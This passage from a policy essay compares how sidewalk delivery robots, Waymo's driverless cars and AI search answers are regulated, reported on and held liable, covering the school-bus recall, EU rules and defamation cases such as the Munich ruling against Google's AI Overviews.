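Sidewalk robots face much lighter rules. According to Hindustan Times, Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020, which classes the robots as pedestrians, requires drivers to yield to them at crosswalks and requires the robots to yield to cyclists and people on foot. A duty to yield doesn't establish that a robot can detect everyone it should yield to. The robot that collided with a mobility scooter in West Hollywood had software that was meant to make it yield.

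Chicago admits delivery robots under a temporary pilot, which was due to run until May 2027. Unlike permission under a permanent law, permission under the pilot lapses unless the city renews it, so companies have a reason to supply evidence. But the pilot will produce useful evidence only if somebody decides at the start what to count, such as the number of wheelchair users blocked per thousand deliveries. So far, Chicago's most prominent lessons have come from incidents that broke bus shelters.

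Florida law already gives delivery robots a pedestrian's rights and duties and requires $100,000 of insurance. Miami-Dade County drafted much more detailed local rules in 2026. The July draft, *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026), would have required an annual permit, lights, brakes, obstacle detection and a round-the-clock contact. Operators would have had to report any injury or property damage within 24 hours. Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) describes several limits that the county had changed by November.

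| Limit | July draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on ordinary sidewalks | 10 mph | 8 mph |
| Speed in busy pedestrian areas | 6 mph | 6 mph |
| Speed in crosswalks | 5 mph | 10 mph |
| Longest idle stop on a sidewalk | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

A robot crossing at the doubled crosswalk limit of 10 miles an hour has four times the energy if it hits somebody, but it spends half as long in front of traffic. Engineers on Li and colleagues' panel similarly warned that a strict low-speed limit can turn a machine into an obstruction. The July draft also had conflicting rules on stopping in crosswalks. It required a robot to stop automatically if it lost contact with its operator, but banned robots from stopping in crosswalks. A robot that lost its signal halfway across would have to continue unsupervised to the kerb.

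The July draft required "obstacle detection technology" but set no test for it. Applicants would have had to describe their safety and monitoring procedures, but not to show that they worked. A robot that could not detect glass could therefore have met every equipment rule. The county had the power to attach conditions for public safety, and an inspector who knew what had happened in Chicago might have asked whether the robot could detect glass bus shelters.

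Commissioners were due to hold a final vote on 17 November, and the sponsor had promised a review after a year, according to WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. The plan failed because enforcing it would have cost more than the fees it raised, which county code forbids, as Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) explains. Infobae puts the cost of two inspectors and a clerk at $251,773 a year. To cover that from fines alone, the county would have needed 504 fines of $500 a year, so funding would have depended on companies continuing to break the rules. A higher permit fee would avoid that dependence, though it would burden small operators most.

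Miami Beach, a city in the county, had already adopted its own rules in February. They require better visibility, active monitoring, insurance and proper documents, according to Miami Today's *Miami Beach puts delivery robots on shorter leash* (2026). An operator's obligations can therefore change when its robot crosses a city boundary.

### What stands in for a permit in search

Google needs no permit to show AI Overviews to a billion people. It relies on its own tests and its own limits on when Overviews appear, whereas drone operators must satisfy a regulator. Those limits are a kind of operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is designed to operate), but Google does not publish the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check whether the system stays within them.

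The European Union's Digital Services Act is the closest thing to outside assurance. Its strictest duties apply to search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit every year and publish reports on the results. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

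These duties apply to AI answers. In March 2024 the Commission formally asked Google and Microsoft how they were handling the risks of generative AI in their search engines, including false information the AI makes up. The assessments are public and repeated every year, which no sidewalk-robot rule in Pennsylvania or Miami-Dade requires.

Still, each company writes its own assessment and chooses its own auditor. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for answers or require companies to publish their error rates. An auditor could reasonably find that Google has a sound procedure for assessing risks to public health, even if nobody has measured how often AI Overviews recommend a dangerous dose.

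The assessments also cover a whole service, whereas a safety case covers a particular use. Google could write one for questions about medicine doses, because it already applies stricter standards to health searches and so must have some way to identify them. The sub-claims might be that the dose matches an official source, that the Overview states who the dose is for, and that no Overview appears if the sources disagree. Anyone could then propose defeaters, such as a pregnant woman not mentioning her pregnancy in her search.

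## Incident reports, recalls and liability

Even a careful safety case rests on some assumptions that turn out to be false in use. After release, companies and regulators learn about these false assumptions mainly from incident reports. They can respond with a recall, which is a formal correction of a safety defect, and courts can make a company pay for harm it has already caused. Waymo's trouble with school buses, which federal agencies are still investigating, is a good test of how well reports and recalls work for software.

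### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and down its other side, passing near pupils who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency acted on a media report and had no reports from Waymo. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

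The Atlanta case, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, led Austin's school district to review video from the cameras on its buses' stop arms. The district found violations by Waymo cars that its bus drivers had never reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 14 November it had 19 violations on video. Atlanta's schools had recorded six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

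In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping for a school bus. The software is designed to keep the cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car to clear the way.

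Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent software change, which reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It owned all the vehicles and had already updated them, so none had to be taken to a garage. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes a similar recall in early 2024, of software that was no longer on any of its cars.

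Waymo's explanation is specific and believable, but it can't account for every incident. Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the August release, so at least a few cars must have passed buses for another reason. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, though some of those may not have led to a citation.

### After the update

In a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district, Austin ISD, complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because the rollout took until 17 November and the cars involved may still have had the old version. Later cases are stronger evidence. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a 20th citation in Austin after Waymo said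 it had fixed the problem. According to the NTSB, two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine when the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

The Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

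On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the remedy failed, although a query can lead to a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

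NHTSA and Waymo can both be right, because neither has given a rate. The two school districts' figures suggest about 25 incidents before the remedy date and 7 in the following ten weeks. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the remedy, so if it counted those 25, it must know of at least 26 later ones, most of which are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency marked its total as confidential.

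Even if an update fixes a problem fairly well, most incidents can come after it because the period after it is longer than the period before. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the 9 weeks before the update and 45 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60 percent came after the update, but the weekly number fell from 3.3 to 1.25. If the fleet was also growing, incidents per mile fell even more.

Waymo's figure has a different weakness, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and follows it up. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* explains that Austin has automatic cameras on its buses, but reports from Atlanta depend on observers catching a car in the act. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. Still, Austin recorded 19 violations in under three months in 2025, so if its cameras have been running and have caught nothing since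 March, Waymo's cars have very probably improved there.

### What counts as a repair?

Waymo's defect was a behaviour, which can have several causes, whereas the repair in an ordinary recall is complete once a mechanic has replaced the faulty part, such as a cracked bolt.

In the recall report, Waymo described one cause and tied it to the software releases between 20 August and 5 November 2025. On that definition, the repair was complete when the last car received the new version, even if a car later drove past a school bus for some other reason. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, instead defines the problem as passing a bus that is loading or unloading or has its stop arm out, whatever the reason. Under NHTSA's definition, the repair is complete only when the cars no longer do this, or do it extremely rarely.

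The 12 January incident in Austin shows how much the two definitions differ. The car stopped and waited until a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this. Engineers need to know the cause to change the right software, but a regulator should judge the repair by the car's behaviour, because a child crossing in front of the bus is in the same danger whatever the cause.

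The software also keeps changing. The features that keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses existed before August 2025, and according to Waymo, they caused this problem only when a new release changed the predictions they relied on. Another release could disrupt them again, so a claim that the problem is fixed applies only to one version of the software. The cars may be running a different version a few months later.

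Waymo's cars had similar trouble with freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise a zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company then filed another recall over closed lanes but had no remedy yet.

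In both cases the software prioritized a sensible aim (letting a bus through, avoiding a hazard) over a more important one. An engineer who corrects one such trade-off can disturb others.

EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo wants further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that companies can update over time. This is a reasonable request, because if every small correction required a recall, the public would stop paying attention to recalls, and companies might put off minor improvements to avoid the paperwork. Companies should still have to show that a named, dangerous behaviour has stopped.

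### Tests a regulator could require

Waymo's recall report states that the company released the update after "successful validation", but does not describe how the company validated it. A regulator could ask for the results of specific tests.

The quickest way to test the new software is to replay old incidents. NHTSA has demanded video of each violation, starting at least 30 seconds before it, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of where others would go. Waymo could run its new software on these incidents and show that the car stays where it is. However, once the new software acts differently from the old, the recording no longer shows how the bus and other drivers would have responded, so engineers have to simulate their responses. The company may also have adjusted its software to suit these cases. A regulator could guard against that by changing details, such as the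 bus's lane, and keeping some of the variations secret. If a remote assistant was involved, the test should include wrong answers from the assistant.

In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a closed-course trial, and Waymo tested two cars for four hours. The district then recorded another two or three violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

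A trial in a parking lot can easily miss a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 500, it has an 82 percent chance of getting through 100 runs without a mistake (0.998¹⁰⁰). A parking lot also lacks most of the traffic that might lead the software to calculate that the car is in somebody's way. Closed courses are more useful for testing situations too dangerous to try on a street, such as a child-sized dummy moving out from in front of the bus.

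Koopman wants federal safety standards to include tests of how automated vehicles behave around school buses, red lights and crosswalks. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car that had passed then broke the same rules in traffic.

The most convincing evidence would be a measured fall in violations per stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one, and Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week. If the number is 5,000 a week and the faulty software drove past one bus in 2,000, the fleet would need 60,000 encounters without a violation, or 12 school weeks, to show with 95 percent confidence that the new rate is at least ten times lower. The regulator could check Waymo's count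 of violations against video from Austin's buses to see whether the company had missed any.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo told Axios that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers. A published count of encounters and violations would show which claim is closer to the truth.

During those 12 weeks, Waymo would be testing the repair on real children. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that the company should stay away from school buses until it solves the problem. One of his readers objects that a car that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. This is a strong objection to the Austin district's demand, which covered more than eight hours a day. During those hours, many passengers would travel with human drivers, who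 have far more injury crashes per mile than Waymo.

The objection is much weaker against the narrower measures Koopman mentions, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep away from buses. NHTSA already recognises such restrictions as an interim remedy. When Waymo recalled its cars for driving into floodwater, NHTSA (2026) recorded tighter weather limits and new maps as the interim remedy and asked for a description of the permanent one.

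Each new release should have to pass the old tests before it reaches the road. Koopman also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force the cars to stop operating, at least in the conditions where the violations occur. The regulator could then act before anyone had worked out the cause.

### Who has to report what

NHTSA's crash-reporting order sets the main reporting duty for driverless cars. The version in force since June 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report lesser crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. After a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company filed its report on 28 January, according to NHTSA.

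The order does not require a report when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because no crash has occurred. NHTSA had to ask about such incidents separately in its letter to Waymo. Dangerous driving behavior can therefore be missing from the federal data until it causes a crash.

Under the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, the pilot has ten days to report an accident that causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately if an accident kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages a drone that has an airworthiness approval. The NTSB rule covers a drone that hits a crane and burns, but it may not cover one that clips a cable and lands safely, as one of Amazon's did in Texas, even though a slightly different path could have brought it down on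 someone.

Federal law does not seem to require anyone to report injuries involving sidewalk robots. Cities can require reports as a condition of a permit. Miami-Dade's failed ordinance would have required such reports within 24 hours.

Because each organisation counts something different, the same problem with school buses has produced very different totals.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
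|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, October 2025 | Reports that prompted its investigation | 1 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Citations it linked to the August release | 12 |
| Austin schools, January 2026 | Violations documented by the district | 23 |
| Atlanta schools, January 2026 | Violations recorded since May 2025 | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents as its editors group them | 1 |
| NHTSA, November 2026 | All reported incidents it identified | Confidential |

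The AI Incident Database is a voluntary collection that relies heavily on news stories. It files Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025) under a single incident. That is reasonable for recording distinct kinds of failure, but anyone using the database to estimate how often driverless cars break the law would count 19 reported violations as one.

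The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles and groups those that seem to describe the same event. It may have the opposite problem, counting one event several times. The school-bus problem was in the news when the investigation opened, when Waymo announced the recall and when NHTSA opened the query, so the software could file it as several incidents. Both collections also miss failures that no journalist writes about. They are useful for finding examples but poor for calculating rates.

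Official figures can contain duplicates too. NHTSA told Waymo to count a complaint and a field report about the same crash separately, because the agency wanted to know how many of each the company had received. Adding the two counts would overstate the number of crashes.

No comparable system exists for errors in AI search. A useful report would contain the exact search, the time and place, the full answer and its links, copies of the cited pages, and the software version. The company would need to save all this immediately, since AI Overviews are rarely worded the same way twice. The report should also estimate how many people saw the same false claim, describe any known harm, and explain what the company changed and how it checked that the error had stopped. A wrong dose shown to a thousand people would count as one fault and a thousand exposures, and recording both numbers would avoid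 the confusion over the school buses.

Reporting every minor error, such as a wrong film date, would be impractical for Google. A regulator could limit the reporting duty to serious categories, such as wrong medicine doses, wrong emergency instructions and false accusations against a named person or company. Searches can reveal illnesses and other private matters, so published reports would have to leave out anything that identifies the user.

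### A false accusation in Munich

Two publishers in Munich found that, for some searches, Google's AI Overviews associated them with scams and subscription traps. The system had confused them with other companies, and the source pages contained no such accusation. The publishers sent Google a formal demand to stop and, when it did not respond properly, took it to the Regional Court of Munich. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes the decision.

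Germany's highest civil court had earlier treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they show, because they help people find other people's content. The Munich court, however, held Google directly liable for statements in its AI Overviews. The overviews combined material from other sites into "independent, new, and substantive statements", including warnings and advice, so the court treated those statements as Google's own.

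Google argued that users know AI can be unreliable and can check the links. The court said that being able to check did not excuse a false statement that readers could understand without further research. It added that Google could compare its statements with the source pages. If Google were not liable, the publishers would also have nobody to sue, because none of the linked sites had made the accusation.

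That last argument applies most clearly to failures of claim fidelity. If an Overview had accurately repeated a lie from a cited page, the victim could have sued the page's owner. Google might still be liable too, because the court viewed the summary as Google's own statement.

The court issued a temporary injunction and ordered Google to pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. No appeal decision seems to have been published. In Germany, a temporary injunction case can't go beyond the regional appeal court, so the country's highest civil court could settle the question only in a full lawsuit.

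### How American and Canadian claims differ

In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from most claims over content that somebody else supplied. The question raised in Munich therefore also arises there, because an AI answer could be seen as the company's own content or as a rearrangement of other people's. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview containing the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware the same year over false accusations generated by its AI models.

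American plaintiffs usually also have to prove fault. A private company may have to show only that the publisher was careless, but a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. That test is hard to apply to a program that generates a new sentence for each user. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a claim by the radio host Mark Walters over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about mistakes and to the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The Munich court gave much less weight to what users know about AI.

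*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a customer who relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund. It told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that Moffatt could have read the linked page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

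The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but the situation is common, and a company that uses a chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions will have trouble arguing that they should not have relied on its answers.

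### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

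An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the damage once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

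The rules normally let a manufacturer defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If Waymo had sold its cars in Europe under these rules, it could not have escaped liability for an injury by showing that the cars were safe until the August software release.

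The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers. According to its introductory text, information is not a product. Someone who fell ill after taking a wrong dose given in an AI Overview would therefore probably have to persuade a court that defective software, and not merely false information, caused the harm. Courts have not yet decided how to separate the two when producing information is all the software does.

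### One injury under different rules

Suppose a sidewalk robot stops at a ramp and asks a remote assistant whether the way ahead is clear. The assistant overlooks a man bending to tie his shoe and answers "Yes". The robot drives into him and breaks his wrist.

| Rule | How it would apply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash order | It covers motor vehicles, so it would require a report from a driverless taxi but not from this robot | There may be no public record |
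| American negligence law | An employer usually has to pay for a mistake that an employee makes at work | If the assistant works for a contractor, the two companies may blame each other |
| American product liability | The man could argue that the design was defective because one answer was enough to set the robot moving | He may have to show that a safer design was practical |
| The EU directive | He would not have to prove that anybody was careless | It is unclear whether the assistant's answer is part of the product |

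The EU directive treats some digital services, such as traffic data for a navigation system, as components of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. A remote assistant's answer to a robot's question is a less obvious example. But the man could avoid the issue by arguing that a robot is defective if one wrong answer can make it drive into someone its own sensors ought to detect. The Austin school bus incident would support his argument, because it had already shown the whole industry that remote assistants make this kind of mistake.

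Under any of these rules, the man would need the question, the picture the assistant received, the answer and the software version, all of which the company has. A European court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the robot was defective. An American court can also order disclosure, but the man would first have to find a lawyer willing to take a case about a broken wrist.

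### Does liability make companies careful or secretive?

The argument that liability improves safety is mainly about money. Suppose that having a second assistant check each answer costs $200,000 a year and prevents one injury a year, for which the company would otherwise pay $300,000. Adding the check saves the company $100,000 a year. If only half of the people it injures make a claim, the check prevents an expected $150,000 in payments, which is less than it costs.

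Liability is weakest against harms that are small, hard to trace or have not happened yet. An award of C$812 won't change how an airline tests its chatbot, though the publicity might. The Austin district's tickets were $300 each, so even if all 23 incidents there had been ticketed, the total would have been $6,900, which is trivial for a company of Waymo's size.

The opposing argument is that a company that fears lawsuits will record and publish less about its failures. The EU directive lends some support to this argument, because it lists a recall among the circumstances a court should consider when deciding whether a product was defective. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

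The school-bus case does not settle whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies withhold information. Waymo described the cause of the defect in some detail, but it filed the recall only after a federal investigation had begun, and the total number of incidents is still secret. Waymo might have withheld the same information to protect its reputation or trade secrets, even if nobody could sue.

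The conflict between disclosing failures and limiting liability is much less serious where the law requires disclosure. NHTSA warned Waymo by letter that failing to answer fully could bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation, to a maximum of about $139 million, so staying silent could cost more than most injury claims. American law also bars NTSB reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the agency can publish the causes of an accident without deciding who pays. Koopman argues that these reports help other companies learn from problems that would otherwise remain secret.

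Regulators could require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems as well as crashes, while leaving injured people free to sue. The risk of lawsuits gives sidewalk-robot companies a reason to keep quiet about injuries, and they have hardly any duty to report them.
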